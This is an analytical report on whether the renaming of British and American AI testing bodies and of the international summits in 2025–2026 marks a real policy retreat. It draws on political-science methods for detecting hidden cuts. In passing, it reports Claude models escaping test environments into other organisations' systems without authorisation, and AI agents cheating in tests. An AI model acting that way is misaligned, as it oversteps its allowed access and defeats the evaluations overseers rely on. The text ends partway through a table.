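# Telling a change of words from a real retreat in AI safety governance

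## What changed between 2023 and 2026, and what the dispute is about

AI safety governance consists of the public bodies, laws, international agreements and company promises that governments and AI developers use to try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of it concerns frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. From early 2025, the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing bodies, and the hosts of the international summits dropped it from the summit titles. Observers have disagreed since then about whether the safety work was dropped too.

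### The height of 2023 and 2024

In spring 2023 Rishi Sunak's government in Britain announced £100 million for an AI Foundation Model Taskforce, whose stated job was to secure "sovereign capabilities" and wide adoption of the technology. Within months the government had turned the taskforce towards safety under a new head, Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had warned against rushing to build human-level AI. In November it became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the first government body of its kind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts this history. It matters for what came later because the British body had already changed its name twice before 2025, and in 2023 the new wording came with a new purpose.

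The United States set up a counterpart inside NIST, the federal standards agency. It has since had three names, so this report calls it "the US centre" throughout. Both institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon, and try to do so before release (pre-deployment testing). Their access to the models depends on testing agreements that companies enter voluntarily.

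The diplomatic side began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers went further in a joint statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which called for tests of potentially harmful capabilities both before and after release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments under which leading developers would publish safety frameworks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds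 them.

Two instruments went beyond promises and created binding duties, meaning legal obligations that the state can punish companies for breaching. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report training runs and safety tests to the government for systems more advanced than any then existing. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, set rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The initial threshold for these extra duties was 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which only a handful of models had exceeded when legislators proposed it. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. Britain had no equivalent law, though Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised one.

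Much of this high point consisted of intentions. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given UK AISI access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access improved later that year. NIST's published list of the US centre's output includes a joint pre-deployment test with UK AISI from when both still had "safety" in their names.

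### The turn of 2025 and the partial return of 2026

The main events after that, in order:

- January 2025: President Donald Trump returns to office and at once scraps the Biden administration's AI policies, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) recounts with approval.
- February 2025: the Paris summit carries the title "Action". The US and the UK decline to sign its statement, and Britain renames UK AISI the AI Security Institute.
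- June 2025: the US centre becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Early 2026: the Delhi summit carries the title "Impact".
- May 2026: the US centre signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models.
- September 2026: six companies sign a safety accord at the White House, and Trump orders federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The US centre takes its third name, CAISSI, that autumn.

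Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the May agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

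The return was partial, at least in law, because the June order does not restore the 2023 reporting requirement. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The same section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

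### Reframing and retreat

Reframing is a change in the names, reasons or slogans attached to a policy, whether or not the policy itself changes. Retreat is a reduction in what a government or company requires, funds, staffs, tests or enforces, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline is either an earlier state of affairs or an earlier promise.

On these definitions, a change of words and a real retreat can happen together or separately. A ministry can rename an institute and cut it on the same day, do either without the other, or do neither. Because all four combinations are possible, a new name alone cannot show whether a retreat took place.

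| | Substance holds | Substance falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Words hold** | Continuity | Retreat without reframing |
| **Words change** | Reframing without retreat | Reframing and retreat together |

The "super intelligence" order is close to a pure case of changing the words without retreating. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order gives the new term whatever meaning US law already gives to "artificial intelligence", and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December 2026, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order could still lead to a real retreat, because it also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. If Congress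 adopted a definition that covered fewer systems, any duty that depended on it would shrink too.

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he removed both the language of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and the duty to report, so the change was easy to notice. A retreat is much harder to see when the language stays the same. An institute could keep its name, website and mandate while a third of its posts stood vacant, and an observer who followed only announcements would record no change. Continuity is also easy to overlook because it makes no news.

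The table leaves out cases where the substance of safety governance grows, sometimes while safety language is being dropped. In May 2026, the month of the new testing agreements, NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the name of the industry consortium it runs and opened the consortium to new members, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

It also does not cover the opposite case, in which talk of safety returns without new substance. The obvious candidate is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The list is serious on paper, but the accord creates no regulatory requirement,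 and Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Its backers also disagreed about what it amounted to. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". In September the accord had added only words, though it will have added substance if the firms appoint outside auditors and act on what they find.

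### Why the choice of baseline matters

Much of the disagreement about whether a body has shrunk comes from people measuring against different things, and their honest answers can be far apart. Suppose a country's testing institute has 50 evaluators in 2024, or 600 evaluator-months of work a year. Companies release ten frontier models that year, and a thorough test of each takes 60 evaluator-months, so the institute can just about test them all. The government promises 75 evaluators by 2026 and delivers them, raising capacity to 900 evaluator-months a year. By then, though, companies release 15 frontier models a year, and a thorough test of each takes 120 evaluator-months because the models can work unsupervised for days at a time. Testing all 15 would take 1,800 evaluator-months.

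| Baseline | Evaluator-months a year | How the 900 of 2026 compares |
|---|---|---|
| What existed in 2024 | 600 | Larger by half |
| What the government promised in 2024 | 900 | Exactly as promised |
| What the models of 2026 require | 1,800 | Half of what is needed |

A minister can correctly say that the institute has grown by 50 per cent, an auditor that it is on plan, and a critic that it can properly test seven of the 15 new models, although it used to test every new model.

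Whether the critic is describing a retreat depends on how the government worded its promise. If it promised 75 evaluators, it delivered them, and the institute is inadequate but has not retreated. If it promised to test every frontier model before release, the institute has retreated, because coverage has fallen by more than half against a stated baseline despite the hiring.

The actual promises of 2023 were of both sorts, and they were vague. In the *Safety Testing* statement, the governments planned to invest in testing capability "depending on their circumstances", so an observer has no number to check. The Bletchley Declaration is more demanding than it looks, because its signatories agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks and to keep "sustaining that understanding as capabilities continue to increase". The original agreement therefore included, at least loosely, a standard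 that rises with the models' capabilities, which critics did not invent afterwards.

The exact starting date also matters. In April 2024, Britain's testing body was still waiting for access that companies had promised it, but by the end of that year it was running joint tests with the Americans. The assessment also depends on whether the baseline is existing law or a promise. Britain had no statute on frontier models in 2024, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) both record that it still had none when they appeared. No existing legal duty was lost, but the binding duty promised in Labour's manifesto had not been enacted.

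### Two readings of the renamings

Some observers think the new names mean that governments have given up safety as a goal. They had good reason to think so in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that month that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and a week later Axios reported that the administration was targeting the US centre in its mass firings of probationary staff. In July, after the American renaming, Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* that the new name marked a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The British change drew similar complaints. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*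 that the government seemed to be turning to "a far narrower set of concerns" and had dropped bias from the institute's scope entirely.

On the opposite reading, the new names were a change of wording that let the work survive. The word "safety" had become a liability in Washington. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* notes that some people had come to think the term covered emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. Some members of Congress had backed a bipartisan bill to rename the US centre before the firings came up. The renaming notice from NIST (2025) kept the centre inside the agency and assigned it testing and collaborative research with industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours oversight of frontier AI, welcomed the new focus and asked Congress for enough resources and authority to match. The centre continued testing, including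 a joint evaluation with its British counterpart after both had changed their names.

The view that only the packaging changed has been more accurate about whether testing would continue, since many people in early 2025 expected it to stop. It is weaker on causes, because no one can observe what would have happened to the US centre under its old name. In February 2025, Axios could not tell whether the administration was targeting the institute's mission or just new employees, who are the easiest to fire.

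Part of the dispute is about what "safety" originally covered, and both sides can cite the Bletchley Declaration. It lists fairness, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters that need attention, so a body that no longer looks at bias has given something up. It also singles out frontier risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the renamed bodies still work on those. Loss of control is a less clear-cut case. The signatories were also worried about "unintended issues of control", meaning AI systems that do not do what people intend. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risk and does not mention loss of control, although the centre has published work on AI agents that cheat in tests.

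The two camps are also often arguing about different things. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, acknowledges that each renaming had its own cause but finds that they all moved away from the verification of catastrophic risks before release "as the dominant public frame". This claim is about how governments present their work, so it could be correct even if the number of models tested went up.

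## How political scientists detect hidden and symbolic cuts

Scholars of the welfare state had much the same argument a generation earlier. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher set out to shrink social programmes. Supporters and opponents had reasons to exaggerate how far they got, yet social spending kept roughly its old share of the economy in both countries. To work out what had happened, political scientists had to learn to recognise unannounced cuts and, later, cuts that governments announced but never carried out.

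### Why governments hide cuts

Pierson argued in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that politicians who cut benefits are usually trying to avoid blame. A pension cut hurts an identifiable group at once, while the savings are spread thinly across taxpayers and arrive later. Voters also react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Dividing the losers or compensating some of them can help, but Pierson thought the most important tactic was to make the cut hard to see.

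Before voters can punish a politician for a cut, they have to notice the harm, trace it to a policy and trace the policy to a person. Pierson takes these steps from the political scientist Douglas Arnold and shows how governments obstruct each one. They can spread the harm over time by freezing a benefit while prices rise. At 3 per cent inflation, a frozen benefit loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, and no minister has to announce a cut. They can make the harm indirect, for instance by paying hospitals less and leaving them to charge patients more. They can also hide their role by leaving the cut to local officials or an automatic formula, or by delaying it. Delay worked well in housing. When a government stops building public housing, no current tenant loses anything, and the people who would have lived in the unbuilt homes cannot organise because they do not know who they are.

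This reasoning fits AI safety rules less well than pensions. The benefits of such rules are spread across the whole public, while the costs fall on a few companies that read the rules closely. A government that loosens a rule may want those companies to notice, so an observer should expect some publicized cuts as well as hidden ones, and some prominent announcements that change little.

### Drift

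Pierson concluded that the main parts of both welfare states had survived. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, objected that Pierson relied too much on formal rules and too little on how well the rules still protected people. American programmes had mostly kept their structure, but jobs had become less secure and families less stable, so the same programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Hacker calls this drift, meaning that a policy's effect changes although its structure does not.

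The clearest example is ERISA, a 1974 American law on employee benefits. A minor clause, which almost nobody noticed at the time, exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly. Most plans then came from insurers that pooled risks across many firms. Companies rushed to set up their own plans to avoid both the regulation and the pooling. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy. The law's text stayed the same, but the states lost control over more and more of the health insurance they were supposed to regulate.

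Drift can also be an accident. It becomes a political act when someone proposes an update and someone else blocks it, so an observer can look for failed amendments, reviews that never took place, and thresholds that nobody adjusted. A study that recorded only enacted changes would miss the defeat of American health care reform in the early 1990s, a defeat that Hacker thinks did a great deal to shape social policy.

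Hacker also warns against assuming that a policy should automatically keep up with the world. A claim of drift has to be based on the policy's original aim; otherwise it is only a complaint that the world has changed. By that standard, the invented testing institute described earlier had drifted only if its aim was to test every new model.

Hacker's scheme includes two other quiet changes that matter for renamed bodies. In conversion, people keep an institution but use it for new purposes. In layering, they leave the old institution alone and build a new one beside it. A headcount would miss conversion, because the same number of people may be doing different work.

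### The trouble with choosing a measure

Pierson and his critics disagreed partly because they counted different things. Green-Pedersen (2002) named this problem in *The Dependent Variable Problem within the Study of Welfare State Retrenchment*. The dependent variable is what a study sets out to explain, and scholars were trying to explain retrenchment without agreeing on what it was. By 2004, as Beland and Powell report, Green-Pedersen had concluded that the debate over causes could not get beyond hypotheses until scholars agreed on a definition.

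Spending, the most obvious measure of cuts, can rise even as benefits fall. Suppose a state pays £100 a week to each of a million unemployed people, then cuts the payment to £80 just as a recession raises their number to 1.5 million. Weekly spending rises from £100 million to £120 million, although each claimant gets a fifth less. Allan and Scruggs (2004) instead examined the programmes themselves, using a new data set for 18 countries, and found considerably more retrenchment than others had reported from spending figures.

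Better measures have not ended the argument. Kühner (2007), in *Country-level comparisons of welfare state change measures*, compared several of the newer ones and found that they gave inconsistent, sometimes contradictory, results for the same country. An analyst with several measures available can pick the one that suits their case, which is a good reason to choose a measure before seeing the results.

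### Four ways to dismantle a policy

Political scientists now use "policy dismantling" as the general term. In *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), Bauer, Jordan and colleagues define it as the "cutting, reduction, diminution or complete removal of existing policies". They distinguish four strategies according to whether politicians actively decide to cut and whether they want the public to see it.

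| | Politicians make it visible | Politicians keep it out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| **Active decision to cut** | Active dismantling | Arena shifting |
| **No active decision to cut** | Symbolic action | Dismantling by default |

Active dismantling is the familiar kind of cut. In 1996 Congress openly replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the cash benefit for poor American families, and politicians took credit for the change.

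Arena shifting also involves a real decision, but one made where fewer people are watching or where someone else will take the blame. A national government might hand a programme to local councils without enough money to run it. The shift can be subtler in the EU, where non-legislative acts can change the impact of an environmental law after it has left the legislature (Pollex and Lenschow 2019, *Many faces of dismantling*). Someone who followed only the parliamentary votes would miss this.

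In dismantling by default, politicians let a policy weaken over time by doing nothing. Benefits that do not rise with prices are the standard candidate, and Bauer and colleagues include a study of benefit indexation in four countries. Default overlaps heavily with drift, and it is the easiest of the four to allege without evidence, since any unchanged policy could be called a cut by default. The charge is much stronger when the government had a clear occasion to act, such as an expiring budget or a proposed amendment, and did not act.

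Symbolic action means announcing cuts without carrying them out. Politicians do this when one audience wants cuts and another would punish politicians for making them. *Policy dismantling at EU level*, a study of environmental policy from 1992 to 2016, attributes the lack of significant dismantling partly to early attempts being symbolic. *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?* followed policies that critics had singled out for cutting between 1992 and 2014, and found that many of them stayed the same. This category is probably the most useful of the four for judging a renamed safety institute, because it shows that hostile rhetoric from people in power can be a poor predictor of what they will do.

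One weakness of the scheme is that one of its dimensions depends on intentions. An outsider can see that a decision got little publicity, but usually cannot tell whether anyone meant to hide it. Cases also move between the cells. In the same book, the chapter on Spanish child benefits examines whether policy moved from default to arena shifting, and the one on British water policy examines a possible move from default to symbolic dismantling. It is safer to classify a particular decision at a particular time than to label a whole government.

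### Density and intensity

Researchers use two measures to judge how much a government has cut, since knowing its strategy does not show this. Density is the number of policies or instruments in a field. Intensity is how strict and broad they are, and how well the state enforces them. In *Measuring environmental policy change*, Knill, Schulze and Tosun calculated both for clean air policy, then tested how far those policies explained emissions of air pollutants.

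An invented law shows why both are needed. The Model Safety Act covers 20 AI developers and imposes two duties: an outside laboratory must test each model before release, and an outside auditor must visit each developer every year. The regulator inspects 80 per cent of the developers annually. Parliament then amends the Act so that developers may run the tests themselves and submit a signed declaration instead of being audited. They must also publish a safety policy and name a safety officer. A higher size threshold exempts half of the developers, and a smaller budget halves the inspection rate.

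An analyst can score strictness out of three, giving three points if an outsider checks the developer, two if the developer checks itself, and one if the developer only files a document.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in the Act (density) | 2 | 4 |
| Strictness of the two original duties | 3 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| Developers covered | 20 | 10 |
| Share of covered developers inspected each year | 80% | 40% |

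The minister can truthfully announce that the amendment doubled the number of safety duties. But the original duties are now half as strict, the Act covers half as many developers, and the number inspected each year has dropped from 16 to four.

The strictness row excludes the two new duties because averaging in a mild new duty would make a law look weaker even when nothing else in it had changed.

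Combining the rows takes judgement. As percentages of the maximum, strictness, coverage and inspection were 100, 100 and 80 before the amendment, and 50, 50 and 40 after it. Their average falls by half, from 93 to 47, while their product falls by seven-eighths, from 80 per cent to 10. Multiplication makes sense if a duty has no effect without enforcement, but it overstates the cut if most developers obey the law whether or not an inspector comes. Publishing the separate rows lets readers choose how to combine them.

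Definitions of density and intensity also vary. *Policy dismantling and its ripple effects on local policy-making* (*Policy & Politics*, 2025) describes research on Mexico, where local governments set up childcare programmes after the federal government dismantled the national one. In that research, density means a programme's scope and target population, and intensity means its generosity and regulation. Some local programmes took in older children or adolescent parents, whom the national one had not served, while others relaxed the requirements for childcare centres. A study of federal policy alone would have missed these replacements.

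### Labels and practice

A law can score well on both measures and still have little effect on what people do. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because the outside world expects them to. The structure brings legitimacy, but following it strictly would interfere with daily work, so managers let actual practice differ from it and discourage close inspection. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. For example, a factory's safety committee might meet every quarter to sign the minutes while the foremen change nothing about how they work.

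Conversely, an institution can drop a word and keep the practice it described. Under political pressure, a school might delete "inclusion" from all its policies but keep every one of its support teachers. Defenders of the renamed AI testing bodies believe that those bodies have likewise kept doing the same work.

Some policies leave more room for decoupling than others. Hacker contrasts public pensions, where a detailed formula fixes nearly every payment, with tax breaks for workplace benefits, where employers decide what to offer and to whom. The text of a pension law is therefore much better evidence of what people receive than the text of a tax break is. Voluntary agreements between AI companies and governments are closer to the tax break, so a signed agreement is weak evidence that any testing takes place.

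### What the quarrel over democratic backsliding adds

Researchers can study what happens in practice by counting what they can observe or by asking experts. Political scientists have recently argued over which method to trust when judging whether the world is becoming less democratic. Two widely used ratings, from Freedom House and the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), rely heavily on expert judgement and show a modest global decline in recent years. Andrew Little and Anne Meng tested this finding against more easily observed facts. Their index averages 12 indicators, including the share of adults who may vote, whether ruling parties lose elections, winners' vote shares and whether the constitution limits the leader's terms.

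The index stayed mostly flat. Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), offer two explanations for the gap between the index and expert ratings, and both could be partly right. The indicators may miss important kinds of backsliding, or experts may judge the same conduct more harshly than before after years of alarming news coverage.

In reply, V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argued in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that modern autocrats keep elections but attack the press, the courts and civil society, which the index hardly measures. They also showed that the index gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, largely because China's constitution contained term limits and data existed for only four indicators, all of them easy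 to satisfy. Data were often missing for other countries too, and countries with missing data were more likely to be backsliding.

Knutsen and colleagues defend the experts by checking for signs that general pessimism had lowered their scores. Such pessimism should lower scores in most countries together, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries declined clearly, 11 improved, and more than 100 showed no significant change. The declines were also concentrated in areas such as censorship and freedom of expression, while indicators of elections declined less. Pessimistic experts might also go back and lower their old scores. But across the 23 expert-coded indicators used in V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts changed their scores for any variable in 2019 or later, and those who did showed no consistent lean towards pessimism.

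That test is weaker than it looks, because an expert who has become harsher may mark down the new years without changing the old scores. Little and Meng similarly argue that none of the tests directly examines the kind of bias they proposed. They add that nobody has disputed their finding on electoral competition, and that their index was never meant to score single countries. They also ask why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have weakened people's rights, a question their critics have not fully answered.

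In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues found a smaller and later decline in democracy than V-Dem's expert ratings show. They trained a statistical model on data from before 2000 to predict those ratings from 26 observable features, such as vote shares and changes of government. They then used it to predict ratings for the years after 2000, so that experts' moods in those years could not affect the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, V-Dem's global average fell from a peak of 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022. The predicted average peaked at 0.553 in 2017 and fell only to 0.542 by 2022. The method assumes that observable features still mean what they meant before 2000, so it would understate the decline if autocrats have learned to appear more democratic on those features than they are.

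The gap was much wider for Freedom House, whose ratings began to fall in 2006. Around then it also reworded some of its questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, so part of the fall may come from changes in how it produced the ratings.

Neither counts nor judgements are safe to use alone. Knutsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a count, which classifies a country as a democracy if its name contains the word "democratic". Everyone who applied the rule would get the same answer, but it would classify North Korea as a democracy. Counting the government institutes with "safety" in their names would be an equally poor measure. Judgements can capture what counts miss, but many of the people best placed to judge AI safety policy are also worried about it, and they may apply stricter standards as their worry grows. It helps to ask narrow questions, such as "did the institute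 test this model before release?", and to check whether the reported decline is uneven in the way a real one would be.

### A checklist for a suspected retreat

1. Name the baseline before looking at the evidence: a document, its date, and the number or promise in it. Without one, the most a critic can show is that a policy is inadequate.
2. Look for the decision. Someone may have cut openly, moved the choice to a less visible body, or let a proposed update die.
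3. Follow the original duties and tasks, and score their strictness, coverage and enforcement separately. Count new duties on their own line.
4. Compare the paper with the practice, using things such as completed tests, inspections and filled posts.
5. Search for the same work elsewhere, in another agency, at another level of government or under another name.
6. Use at least one count and one informed judgement, and check whether either changed its own rules during the period.
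7. Write down in advance what would prove the suspicion wrong. A claim of retreat fails if the original tasks continue at the baseline level through a full budget year after the change, or if another body has taken them over with equal powers and means. The claim that only the words changed fails if strictness, coverage, staffing or enforcement has fallen below the baseline and nothing has replaced it.

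## Names, mandates and summit declarations

Governments choose and publish their own wording, so it is the easiest evidence of a retreat to find and also the easiest to manipulate. A task list is more useful than a name if an observer compares it line by line with an earlier list and then looks for work that matches the tasks.

### Britain's new name

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The government also hoped a stronger institute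 would make the public more confident about using AI and so help the economy grow.

The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

Critics disagreed about whether the announcement put too little emphasis on safety or too much. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the government was abandoning harms it had promised to tackle through this body, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In a longer statement printed by UKAuthority, the institute also wanted someone to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. AI Now, a research institute critical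 of the technology industry, was more worried about the new ties with the Ministry of Defence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear frontier models for military use before they were ready. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, accused the government of focusing even more on narrow risks when it could have founded an "AI Solutions Institute" to help people use the technology.

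Kyle gave Parliament a fuller defence ten days later. In *AI Security Institute*, a written ministerial statement, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the department was handling bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also warned in both documents that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

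The claim about what the team had always done is only partly true. The UK government's 2023 launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised work on all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. The founding document from Kyle's department, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under one of four evaluation priorities.

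The staff did some of this work too. In one experiment, the AI Safety Institute (2024) invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers, changing details such as the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomat 93 per cent of the time and historian 4 per cent. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13 per cent of the time and historian 74 per cent.

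Even so, that publication partly supports Kyle. The researchers planned to study psychological effects and AI's influence on people's beliefs next, and their summary of areas for pre-deployment testing did not mention bias. The institute had apparently begun to move away from work on bias a year before ministers ruled it out.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge, the scheme Kyle pointed to, is a poor substitute. It supports people who develop remedies for bias, and the government launched it in 2023, before the institute published its experiment. The scheme did not take over the testing of frontier models for bias, so on this one task Britain did retreat from a written baseline.

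Dropping freedom of speech is odder, because the founding document did not list it as an evaluation priority. The closest priorities it listed were disinformation and effects on democracy. Kyle may have been reassuring people, many of them in Washington, who suspected safety bodies of censorship.

### The US centre loses "safety"

In late May 2025, the Trump administration planned to rename the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release gave the centre largely the same responsibilities. Within days, the administration had dropped "safety" from the name. Had it kept the draft name, any change in the centre's tasks would have been much harder to spot.

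Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The promise was odd because the old institute could not censor or regulate anyone. Companies chose whether to give it access and whether to follow its guidance. In remarks that evening, which appear in Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick said people would go to the new centre "voluntarily", as they had to the old one.

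Contemporary accounts differed over what had happened. Washington AI Network reported that Trump was closing the institute. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would shift towards the commercial potential of AI but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". Lutnick's rhetoric supports the first account, but the task list he published with it mostly supports the other two.

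### "Super intelligence"

Trump signed the order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026, hours after hosting nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order covers official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Politico described it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

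Agencies have applied the order retroactively, which creates a practical problem for anyone who studies policy through documents. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a web page from Trump's first term that NIST edited the day after the order. Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024) is a NASA explainer about ordinary AI, written more than two years before NASA had to use the phrase. A new government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents the Genesis Mission of November 2025 as an "SI-for-Science" programme.

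A count of federal documents that mention "artificial intelligence" would therefore show a drop in late 2026 even if every agency had carried on as before. Document numbers can mislead in the same way. The US centre's earlier guidance appeared in the NIST AI 800 series. In November the centre asked for comments on a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model, numbered SP 2400-801. Someone watching only the old series might conclude that the centre had stopped writing guidance, even though NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) had just announced more of it.

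### Task lists side by side

An observer can look past the names by comparing the tasks in the oldest mandate with those in later ones and marking each task as kept, dropped or added. For the US centre, the 2024 column below combines the tasks the Commerce Department announced when it set up the institute with work the institute was doing by the end of that year. The other two columns come from Lutnick's announcement and from the mandate NIST was publishing in November 2026.

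| Task of the US centre | 2024 | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models under voluntary agreements | Yes | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security | Kept |
| Write guidelines on AI security | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Write guidelines on AI safety more broadly | Yes | Dropped | Absent |
| Develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Dropped | Absent |
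| Coordinate with defence, energy and intelligence agencies | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Build up a network of safety institutes abroad | Yes | Dropped | Absent |
| Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of standards | No | Added | Kept |
| Assess adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors | No | Added | Kept |
| Track foreign adoption of AI and international competition | No | Added | Kept |

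Nearly all the change came in June 2025. The 2026 list has the same six points in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other edit replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

One way to tell a new label from a new scope is to put the old word back and check whether the old tasks return. Changing "SI" back to "AI" in the 2026 mandate recovers the 2025 mandate almost exactly, so the autumn renaming changed only the label. The 2025 renaming came with a change of scope, since putting "safety" back into the name would not restore the work on content authentication or remove the instruction to resist foreign rules.

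The lists still have to be checked against the centre's work. At least in this case, the mandate was a better guide to what the centre would start than to what it would stop. NIST followed through on the additions by publishing evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The mandate no longer included cooperation with foreign institutes, but the centre later ran a joint evaluation with UK AISI, and NIST published news of the international network's work. The centre's recent output also includes practices for handling incidents while developers train and test models, a safety subject missing from the six points.

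The natural comparison for UK AISI is between its founding document and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) covered in early May 2025, less than three months after the institute was renamed.

| Subject at UK AISI | 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Kept |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Yes | Kept |
| Strength of companies' safeguards | Yes | Kept |
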